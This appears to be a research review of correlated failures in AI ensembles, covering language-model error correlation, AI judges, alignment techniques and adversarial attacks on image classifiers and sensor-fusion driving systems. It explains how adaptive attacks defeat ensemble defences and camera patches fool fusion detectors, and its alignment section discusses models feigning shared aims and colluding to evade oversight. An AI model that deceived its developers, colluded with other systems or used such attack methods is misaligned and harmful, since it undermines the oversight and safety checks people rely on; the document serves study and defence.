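*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

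They conclude that majority voting does not help because the models fail together. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten percentage points better than the average for all 15, which was 75%, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best. The vote lost to Gemini partly because it gave the weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time, the same weight as the strongest.

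Correlation still greatly reduced the benefit of combining models. Fifteen independent models with an average accuracy of 75% would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions. All fifteen would be correct on about 1% of questions, whereas the real models were all correct on 31%. The questions were either easy for all the models or hard for many of them, so the extra votes often repeated the answer one good model had already given.

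The 98.4% figure is not evidence that any model knew the answer, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer on about 98.7% of questions. The figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group knows the answer but no voting rule can extract it.

Other evidence on committees is also mixed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in committees of different models, error correlation stayed low enough for majority voting to work in practice. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 models on four tasks, finds that errors often fall on the same cases. It also allows the correlation to differ between good and bad cases, a difference that a single average would hide. For example, a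 committee that reviews code might make scattered errors when it rejects sound changes but approve a dangerous change almost unanimously.

### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Averaging has the same weakness as voting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance of an event. Three forecasters with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of components.

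Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their forecasts are off by the same amount in the same direction whichever way it lands, even though neither has made a mistake. Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that this effect doesn't explain all of the models' correlation, but those figures come from other research and may not be directly comparable. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes during training. Removing the questions where this seemed likely left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

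In the prediction-market study by Begin and colleagues, the correlation between copies of one model visibly affected accuracy. A single agent was right 70.2% of the time, and a market of ten copies 67.6%. Markets of 5 to 40 copies did no better than the single agent, at 66% to 70%. Mixing model families lowers the correlation from about 0.68 to about 0.40, which is still far from independence. The models were mostly small, and the questions came from a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors more common than elsewhere.

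*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in rough numerical estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen small models answered each question repeatedly. Each model's answers to a question varied independently around their average, so averaging them would remove that variation. But different models' averages were wrong in the same direction, and their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme values. Averaging over more models therefore cancels the random variation but leaves most of the shared bias, so the result can look precise while being far from the truth.

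### Do better models fail more alike?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. The more alike models' mistakes are, the less each extra model adds to an ensemble. The study sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Accurate models often agree even when they are independent: two that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The study therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

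Kim and colleagues found the same trend, even after allowing for shared developers and, where known, shared architecture. However, the two studies overlap because both use the Hugging Face leaderboard. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing a mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of apparent errors for accurate models than for less accurate ones. Neither explanation rules out a real convergence, and Goel and colleagues found the trend in every subject category they examined.

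For code, Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend. Stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, although programs from the same strong model still failed together. This may be because weak models make the same elementary mistakes, such as choosing a method that is too slow, while strong models make only subtler ones. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, strong models may rule out the absurd options and then choose the same plausible wrong answer. The direction of the trend may therefore depend on the task.

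It is also unclear whether newer models are becoming more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers 105 models gave when asked, for example, to name a language or a colour. Newer releases from six major developers gave somewhat more conventional answers, but the trend became too weak to distinguish from chance once the comparison separated small models from large ones. The answers were matters of taste, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether models make the same errors.

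### Why separately built systems share failures

A shared specification is the simplest reason separately built programs fail together. If it contains a mistake, every program that follows it correctly will be wrong, and if it is ambiguous, several developers may choose the same unintended reading. Missing information has the same effect on AI models. Two of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. Almost every model failed these questions, and adding more models without the documents would not have helped.

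Even with a perfect specification, people and AI systems both have trouble with some inputs, such as boundary cases and geometry that looks simpler than it is. But difficult inputs cannot fully explain why language models make similar errors. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, but that errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, too little to account for this trend.

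Training data is another likely cause, because all the large developers draw heavily on the public internet. If a misconception or a piece of insecure code appears there many times, unrelated models can learn it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same errors. Spiro found that models' forecasting biases across five subject areas resembled the biases human forecasters had before ChatGPT appeared. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but five subject areas are too few to establish that.

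Models may also have a common ancestor, because developers often train an existing model further or train a new model on another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared base architecture added about 8 percentage points to the rate at which two models agreed when both were wrong, and a shared developer added about 7. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points.

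Company names and model families are nevertheless poor guides to independence. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Among the small models that made numerical estimates, pairs from the same family were not clearly more correlated than other pairs. In the Colombian benchmark, Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to another Claude model's. That comparison includes correct answers, so the similarity is partly due to strong models getting the same questions right.

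Later stages of training can also make errors more correlated. One common stage is preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or other models have rated highly. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this step. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. Because only that step had changed, this is stronger evidence that preference training caused the increase than a comparison between unrelated models would be.

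The experiment shows that preference training makes copies of one model repeat each other, but it doesn't show that models from different companies converge for the same reason. Goel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that they do, having found a stronger link between accuracy and similar mistakes among models trained to follow instructions. Making a model's answers more random can reduce the correlation between copies. In the market study, the highest randomness setting lowered the correlation to 0.21 but also cut accuracy from about 70% to 62%.

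Finally, AI agents built on models from different companies may receive the same instructions, search the same documents and use the same software to check their work. If a document contains a false statement, they may all repeat it. Ghanem argues that standards for checking software rely on the wrong kind of independence. They define it as technical, managerial and financial separation between the checking organisation and the developer, but two separate organisations can meet that definition while using the same AI model.

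### When one model checks another

A system can have one model do the work and another check it, instead of having models vote. An error gets through only if the first model makes it and the second misses it. Suppose a model writes a security flaw in 10% of programs and a checker misses 10% of flaws in general. If the two fail independently, a flaw gets through in 1% of programs. But if the checker misses half of the flaws that this model tends to write, a flaw gets through in 5% of programs.

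Evidence from AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, suggests that models don't fail independently. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was greater for models from the judge's own developer. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that all of them gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, but on the multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

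AI models that check decisions as a group can also fail together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers AI agents that vote on changes to a computer system, such as giving an account more access. Voting protocols can tolerate a limited number of malicious participants but assume that the rest judge correctly. If the rest use the same model or read the same misleading evidence, they can follow every rule of the protocol and still approve a dangerous change. The paper proposes a separate limit for honest participants who make the same mistake, which developers would have to estimate from data. Using different models would raise the number of tolerable errors only if measurements showed that the models made different mistakes.

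Ghanem recommends adding checks that work in a different way, such as conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs. These don't rely on patterns of normal code learned from the same data as the model that wrote the code. But each covers only certain kinds of fault, and a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether AI models that write, defend and attack software all fail together.

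### Do AI alignment techniques fail together?

AI alignment techniques are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Because no single technique is fully reliable, many developers and researchers favour using several, so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai ask whether the techniques would fail independently. In their example of ten techniques, the chance that all fail ranged from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.1, depending on how correlated the failures were.

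To judge where real techniques might lie between those extremes, they examined seven of them:

- **Human feedback** rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** uses another AI model to do the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.
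- **Representation engineering** finds and changes the patterns inside a model that are linked to traits such as dishonesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail: developers refuse to accept its drawbacks; AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly; a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims; AI systems collude; training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely; checking work is about as hard as doing it; or a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

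The table gives their judgement of whether each technique is vulnerable to each condition:

| Technique | High cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Misbehaviour from narrow training | Checking is hard | Dangerous behaviour in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
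| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to add to today's models, but they share five vulnerabilities. For example, if human raters can't tell whether a very capable model's answer is true, replacing them with a weaker AI rater may not solve the problem. Using all three could therefore add much less protection than using three techniques that fail independently.

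Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. The only condition marked as a problem for both is dangerous behaviour in new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they note that whether debate works in practice is still an open question. They also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as existing techniques.

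The table contains informed judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are uncertain because they don't match the paper's text. The table marks iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also describe a large increase in capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table has a question mark there. Their analysis leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might catch failures that training techniques miss.

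Two techniques that share a "yes" also won't necessarily fail together every time. Suppose one of these conditions has a 10% chance of occurring and three techniques are vulnerable to it. If the condition always defeats all three, the chance that they all fail is 10%. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing when the condition occurs, the chance is about 1.3%. The table can show which combinations might fail together, but to estimate the risk, researchers would have to expose several techniques to the same condition and count how often they all fail.

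## Does an ensemble of models withstand an attacker?

An attacker can search for an input that makes several models fail together, rather than wait for one to occur by chance. Researchers have studied this mostly with image classifiers, because pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and an example made to fool one model often fools another.

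Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and in the usual test the attacker can change each value by at most 8. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

Models trained on the same photographs tend to pick up the same cues. Some cues, such as the outline of an animal, survive small changes to the pixels. Others are faint patterns that people don't notice. These patterns are more common in one class than another, and a small change to the pixels can reverse them. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes the transfer of attacks between models to these fragile cues. The cues improve accuracy on ordinary images, so separately trained models all learn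 to rely on them.

Two very simple classifiers show the geometry. Each multiplies the pixel values x by a set of weights w, adds up the results to get a score w · x, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Suppose both weight vectors have length 1 and both classifiers give a photograph of a cat a score of 1. The quickest way to lower the first score is to push the image directly against w₁. If θ is the angle between the two weight vectors, a push of length d changes the scores by

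first classifier: −d; second classifier: −d cos θ

At an angle of 20°, the cosine is 0.94. A push of 1.1 lowers the first score to −0.1 and the second to −0.03, so both classifiers are wrong even though the attacker used only the first. At a right angle, the cosine is zero, so a push of any size against the first classifier leaves the second score at 1.

But an attacker who knows both classifiers can push in the direction opposite to w₁ + w₂. Each score then falls by d cos(θ/2), which is 0.71d at a right angle, so any push longer than 1.41 fools both. Fooling N classifiers at right angles to one another takes a push of length √N, or 1.73 for three and 10 for a hundred. If the classifiers vote, the attacker needs to fool only a majority. Angles wider than 90° would make the attack harder, but classifiers with nearly opposite weights give opposite answers on most images, so they can't all be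 accurate.

Many neural networks are roughly linear over small changes to the input. For these changes, the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels affects the output fastest, takes the place of w.

### Combining weak defences

By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences that each worked a little. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of defences against an attacker who knew how they worked, and all three failed. The attacker found adversarial examples for every image tried against the first two.

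The first combination, feature squeezing, classifies an image once as it is, once with fewer colours and once with its pixels smoothed. If the answers differ too much, it rejects the image. Its developers reported 99.74% accuracy at telling altered images from normal ones, but they used attacks that were not designed to get past the defence. On handwritten digits, He and colleagues needed changes only 23% larger to beat the combination than to beat colour reduction alone.

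On CIFAR-10, the search for changes that get past colour reduction alone probably missed some smaller ones. The changes it found averaged 0.95, against 0.60 for the combination, which made the combination seem weaker than one of its parts. That can't be quite right, because an image that gets past the combination will nearly always get past colour reduction too.

The second combination joined one general classifier with specialist classifiers, each trained on digits that attacks tend to confuse. Fooling all of them took changes 81% larger than fooling a single classifier. The third combined three unrelated detectors of adversarial examples and raised the necessary change by 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. Despite these increases, He and colleagues judged the altered images indistinguishable from the originals.

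Of the images that evaded either of the first two detectors, 92% to 96% also evaded the third, so the third added little protection once an attacker had beaten one of the others. But only about 20% of the images that evaded the third detector also evaded either of the others.

Voting can even help the attacker. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) ran one network 50 times with random noise and took the most common answer. Voting was about 8 percentage points more accurate than a single run under weak attacks, but less accurate under strong ones. This is probably because a larger vote makes the wrong answer more certain once most runs are wrong on an input, which is the explanation Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs.

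### Training models to have different weaknesses

Developers can train the models in an ensemble to differ. ADP, a method from 2019, trains them to predict the same correct class but rank the wrong classes differently. GAL, from the same year, pushes the models' gradients apart, much like widening the angle between the two linear classifiers. TRS, from 2021, also pushes the gradients apart and makes each model respond more smoothly to small changes in its input.

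DVERGE discourages the models in an ensemble from relying on the same fragile cues. For example, it slightly alters a photograph of a dog so that one model's internal features resemble those for a cat, then trains the other models to label the altered photograph "dog". Yang and colleagues measured how often an attack that fooled one model in an ensemble of three also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% with ADP, above 80% between two of the GAL models, and 3% to 6% with DVERGE.

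Training an ensemble's models to differ from one another helps against an attacker who can't inspect the ensemble and has to prepare attacks on other models. Yang and colleagues compared three such training methods, DVERGE, ADP and GAL. They tested each image in 30 altered versions and counted it as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. DVERGE did better than ADP and GAL, and ensembles of five and eight models did better than ensembles of three.

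Yang and colleagues concede that the ensemble's robustness is "still quite low" against an attacker who knows it fully. DVERGE gives the models different weaknesses but doesn't remove them. To remove them, developers can use adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against itself. Combining the two methods gave higher accuracy on ordinary images and transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but made the ensemble less robust to larger attacks by someone who knew the models. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks of a fixed size have to divide their capacity between learning robust cues and learning a variety of fragile ones.

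### Attacking the ensemble as a whole

A transfer rate of 5% can give a false sense of safety because it describes attacks aimed at only one model. If such an attack fools each of two other models 5% of the time, independently, it fools all three only 0.25% of the time. An attacker who aims at all three can instead look for a single change that fools them all, the equivalent of the diagonal push.

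Adaptive evaluation tests a defence against this kind of attacker. The testers know the models, the fusion rule and the rest of the defence, and they design an attack for that system. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports such attacks on thirteen published defences. The attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, although nearly all had already passed some adaptive test by their own developers.

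Three of the defences were ensembles. ADP's developers had reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of at most 2.5 steps out of 255, but their attacks had stopped searching after ten rounds. Longer searches cut this to 10%, and adding a different search method cut it to zero. An ensemble based on error-correcting codes, in which each model answers a different yes-or-no question about the class, fell from 57% to under 5%. EMPIR, a vote among three networks that calculate with different numerical precision, fell from a reported 13.5% to 1.5%, even though the changes were less than a third as large as in the original test.

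For twelve of the thirteen defences, the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked. In the remaining case they didn't reply.

Some of the original results should have raised suspicion. The error-correcting ensemble reportedly had nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each colour value by half its full range. Changes that large can turn every photograph into the same grey square, on which no ten-class classifier can average more than 10%, so the test must have missed attacks that would have worked. Tramèr and colleagues call the usual cause gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer leads the search towards adversarial examples, although they still exist.

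Ensembles can appear more robust than they are because their models' gradients can cancel out. If brightening a pixel makes one model wrong and darkening it makes another wrong, the combined gradient may be close to zero, and a standard attack makes little progress. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) avoided this cancellation by giving more weight to the models that were easier to fool. They tested ensemble defences including ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, and most had robust accuracy at or near zero on CIFAR-10 for changes of about 5 steps out of 255.

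Yu and colleagues also fooled ensembles in which most of the models were still correct. This can happen when the fusion rule averages scores, because one very confident wrong model can outweigh several mildly confident correct ones. A tester who only counts how many models an attack fools may therefore report that the ensemble is safe when its fused answer is wrong.

Choosing one model at random for each input doesn't solve the problem either. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that none of the individual models in its ADP, DVERGE and TRS ensembles was robust. An attack designed for random selection was more effective than a standard one against all three ensembles, and much more effective against DVERGE and TRS.

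In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the design of the networks in error-correcting ensembles and found that these ensembles resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ones. Adversarial training improved them further.

### The dispute over "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed building an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each make a prediction, and a fusion rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. The idea came from observing that when an attack made the full network classify a photograph of a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly indicated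 a dog.

CrossMax is meant to stop one extreme prediction from dominating, much as taking the median of three altimeter readings limits the effect of a false one. It first rescales the scores so that no predictor or class has an advantage just because its scores are large, then takes the median or another high-ranking score for each class.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. They did not use adversarial training, and their reported results were close to or better than those of the best existing defences.

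A few months later, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-examined it. An early version of their paper put the robust accuracy near zero, but Fort found a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its limit of 8 steps from the previous round's image instead of the original. The total change could therefore reach 160 steps out of 255, enough to bury the photograph in noise. The team acknowledged the mistake and published corrected results for models trained with the defence's public code:

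| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that averages predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also allowing for the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the search lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more than any other step beyond AutoAttack. The resulting images also fooled the real system, which still used CrossMax, so CrossMax had done more to make adversarial examples hard to find than to prevent them. The test used only 100 images per dataset, but the drop is far larger than the uncertainty of 2 to 4 percentage points.

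Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the original attack could have found adversarial examples. They modified the network so that every image was certain to have one nearby, but the attack found it only 60% of the time.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, replied that a stronger version of the defence, using all 54 layers of the network, kept more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. This is above 13.8% but less than half the 48% in the original paper. Fort calls the figure preliminary, and a more thorough search could lower it.

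Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, the audience saw two attacked images and mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. The audience had only a few labels to choose from, and two images are weak evidence of how common this is. Zhang and colleagues found that a person could interpret the changes in only some of the images they altered.

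### What can be proved

An attack can only set an upper limit on how robust a defence is, whereas a certificate proves that no change up to a stated size can alter the answer. Randomised smoothing, which Zhang and colleagues list among the few established approaches to robustness, uses an ensemble to provide such a certificate. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, perhaps 1,000, classifies each with the same network and returns the most common answer.

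Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the answers, where p is more than half. The answer can't change as long as the total length of the attacker's change is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) converts the share into a number of standard deviations, which is 1.28 for p = 0.9. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and lies 1.28σ from the image. The attacker must then move the image that far before half of the noisy copies cross the boundary.

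If colour values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the certified limit R is 0.32. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8 steps out of 255 gives a change with a total length of 1.74, more than five times the limit. The certificate covers a change of only about 1.5 steps in every value. More noise can extend the limit, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because p is estimated from a finite number of copies.

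The members of the ensemble are all the same network, and the proof doesn't require them to have different weaknesses. The protection comes from the noise, because a small change to the image can shift only a limited share of the noisy copies across a boundary.

A vote among different models can also have a certificate if enough of its members do. If three of five models are correct and certified for changes up to length 0.3, no such change can overturn the majority. But if none of the models has a certificate, their diversity alone doesn't give the vote one.

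Developers can get a different guarantee by limiting what each model receives. Suppose 20 models each classify a separate vertical strip of an image, and a sticker can cover parts of at most three strips. If the correct class has 12 votes and the runner-up has 5, the sticker can at most narrow the result to 9 to 8. The answer is safe whenever the lead is more than twice the number of models the sticker can affect. However, giving each model only a fragment of the image reduces accuracy, and the guarantee doesn't cover faint changes across the whole image.

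### Renewing models while a vehicle drives

An attacker may also tamper with the models themselves, for example through a flaw in the software that runs them. A vote among three models can tolerate one corrupted model, but given time the attacker may corrupt a second. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues therefore reload one model at a time from a safe copy at regular intervals, even if they have detected no fault.

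Researchers tested periodic renewal of models in a driving simulator with three versions of the same object detector, which they damaged one after another by changing their weights at random. Over eight routes with five runs each, the car collided in 33 of 40 runs without renewal and in none when the system renewed a model every 3 seconds. On one route, collisions increased with the renewal interval, from one in five runs at 5 seconds to two at 7 seconds and three at 9 seconds.

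The runs lasted only about 30 seconds, and a model stayed healthy for 8 seconds on average, so these intervals don't apply directly to a real car. The simulation also favoured damaged models for renewal, picking them two-thirds of the time, which a real system could do only if it could detect the damage.

Wen and colleagues also used a mathematical model to estimate reliability for traffic-sign recognition, with error rates and overlaps measured on real images. Periodic renewal raised the estimate from 90.3% to 95.3% for three models and from 94.4% to 96.7% for two. Two models scored higher than three partly because the calculation doesn't count it as an error when they disagree and give no answer. The estimates for three models are also doubtful, because they are higher when all three models are damaged (92.7%) than when only one is (88.2%).

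The faults in the simulation were random changes to the weights, so it supports renewal as a defence against damage that persists in a model's memory but doesn't show that renewal stops adversarial examples. If an altered road sign fools the original model, it will also fool a fresh copy, so renewal would help only if the replacement had different weaknesses. Wen and colleagues also assume that the voter and the renewal mechanism never fail and that nobody attacks them. An attacker who controlled the voter wouldn't need to fool any of the models.

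## Why can an attack on one sensor defeat a system that has several?

Sensors of different types, unlike the models in an ensemble, don't share an input. A sticker that confuses a camera has no effect on a lidar, so an attacker who uses one leaves the system with correct lidar data. Researchers call an attack on only one sensor a single-source attack. It succeeds when the correct data from the other sensors have too little influence on the fused result.

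### One forged score in a sum

Researchers in biometrics, which identifies people by physical traits, faced this problem before researchers on self-driving cars did. Suppose a lock compares a visitor's face and fingerprint with stored records, scores each match from 0 to 1, and opens if the scores add up to more than 1. The owner normally scores 0.8 for the face and 0.9 for the fingerprint. If bad light lowers the face score to 0.3, the total is still 1.2 and the lock opens. Designers add the scores instead of requiring both to be high so that one poor reading doesn't keep the owner out.

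A stranger might score 0.2 for the face and 0.1 for the fingerprint. A copy of the owner's fingerprint that scores 0.95 raises the stranger's total from 0.3 to 1.15, and the door opens even though the face doesn't match. A forged face that scores 0.95 would also open it, because 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05. The attacker can therefore forge whichever trait is easier. If that is the face, the lock is less secure against forgery than one that checks only the fingerprint.

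In 2009, Ricardo Rodrigues, Lee Luan Ling and Venu Govindaraju studied biometric systems in which an attacker had forged one trait. They proposed fusion rules that account for how easy each trait is to forge. One rule extends the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a score occurs among genuine users and among impostors.

Suppose 50% of genuine users but only 1 in 10,000 impostors get a fingerprint score above 0.9. A score that high counts 5,000 to 1 in the visitor's favour. If 2% of genuine users and 40% of impostors have a face score as low as 0.2, that score counts 20 to 1 against. Together they give 250 to 1 in favour, so a lock that requires 100 to 1 opens. But the 1 in 10,000 figure applies to impostors who use their own fingers. If the designer assumes that 1 in 100 impostors brings a good copy of the user's fingerprint, the fingerprint score counts only about 50 to 1, the total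 falls to 2.5 to 1, and the door stays shut. It would probably also stay shut for the owner when bad light lowers the face score.

### How one false feature spreads

A sum of scores at least leaves two separate numbers that an engineer can inspect. In feature-level fusion, the network mixes the sensors' data long before it produces a score. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, use a simplified network to show what follows. It has two camera features, a₁ and a₂, and three lidar features, b₁ to b₃. Each fused feature is a weighted sum of all five:

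cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

If an attacker alters the image so that a₁ changes by Δ, each fused feature becomes cᵢ + wᵢ₁Δ. Every fused feature that gives a₁ any weight is now wrong, and the later layers of the network receive only fused features.

In an even smaller network, one camera feature a and one lidar feature b both equal 1 when a pedestrian is ahead. The fused features are c₁ = 0.6a + 0.4b and c₂ = 0.3a + 0.7b, so both are also 1. If the attacker pushes a down to −3, c₁ falls to −1.4 and c₂ to −0.2. Both have the wrong sign, even though the lidar feature is correct and has more than twice the camera feature's weight in c₂.

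The correct lidar value is still recoverable, because 2c₂ − c₁ equals 1 before and after the attack. A later layer could learn that calculation, but training would not have rewarded the network for learning it if the camera was never badly wrong in the training data. Contamination therefore depends partly on training. It also depends on the weights, because the attack has no effect if the fusion step leaves out the altered feature.

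### Camera-only attacks on camera-lidar systems

Cheng and colleagues tested six models that fuse camera and lidar data to detect objects in three dimensions. They added a patterned patch to the camera images and left the lidar data unchanged. The attacker had full knowledge of each model. They measured the damage with mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 1 for how well a system detects objects.

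When the patch lay on the road, two of the models missed many of the objects around it. BEVFusion-PKU's mAP fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and its score for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. BEVFusion-MIT's mAP fell from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four models were almost unaffected.

A patch on the object itself worked against all six fusion models. The target's detection score, the model's confidence that the object is there, fell by 79% on average, from 0.728 to 0.156, while the models detected other objects as well as before. The score from a camera-only model fell by 90%, from 0.955 to 0.095, so the lidar gave the target only slight protection.

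The mAP figures come from a single scene, recorded while the car was stopped at a traffic light. Cheng and colleagues designed the patch on the first half of the recording and tested it on the second. In a related test, a patch on the road worked when it was 7 to 9 metres from the car but had little or no effect at 9.5 and 10 metres. They also photographed a real patch near three pedestrians, whose average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The lidar data for that test came from a different scene with a similar layout, and no car was driving. Correct lidar data did not protect research models of the early 2020s in these tests, but the tests did not measure how often attacks would succeed against cars now in service.

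The two models that were vulnerable to a patch on the road both processed images with a transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of an image to any other. At least three of the resistant models used a convolutional network, which works mainly on small neighbourhoods of pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the image regions most sensitive to alteration became more concentrated on the objects. Using a convolutional network may therefore limit how far a patch's effect spreads, but patches on the objects worked against both types of network.

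### When one sensor dominates

Camera-lidar models rely heavily on the lidar, so it is surprising that the lidar does not protect them. The imbalance between sensors is easier to see in camera-radar systems. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested two such systems that detect objects and three that estimate distances. It disturbed one sensor at a time, without using any knowledge of the models. The camera disturbances were several kinds of blur and a lens distortion, and the radar disturbances were wrong distances, false points and missing points.

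The table shows how much performance changed under three of the strongest disturbances. It gives the change in mAP for the detectors, RADIANT and CRN, and the change in average distance error for the other three. A fall in mAP or a rise in distance error means worse performance.

| System | Blurred camera image | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | −25% | −4% | −3% |
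| CRN | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | +116% to +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN | +333% | +17% | +2% |

The 25% fall probably understates the damage to the detectors. The study blurred images from only the front camera, one of six around the car in the dataset. Under nearly every kind of strong blur, each detector's mAP levelled off at about the same value. This suggests that the front view had become almost useless and most of the remaining score came from the other views.

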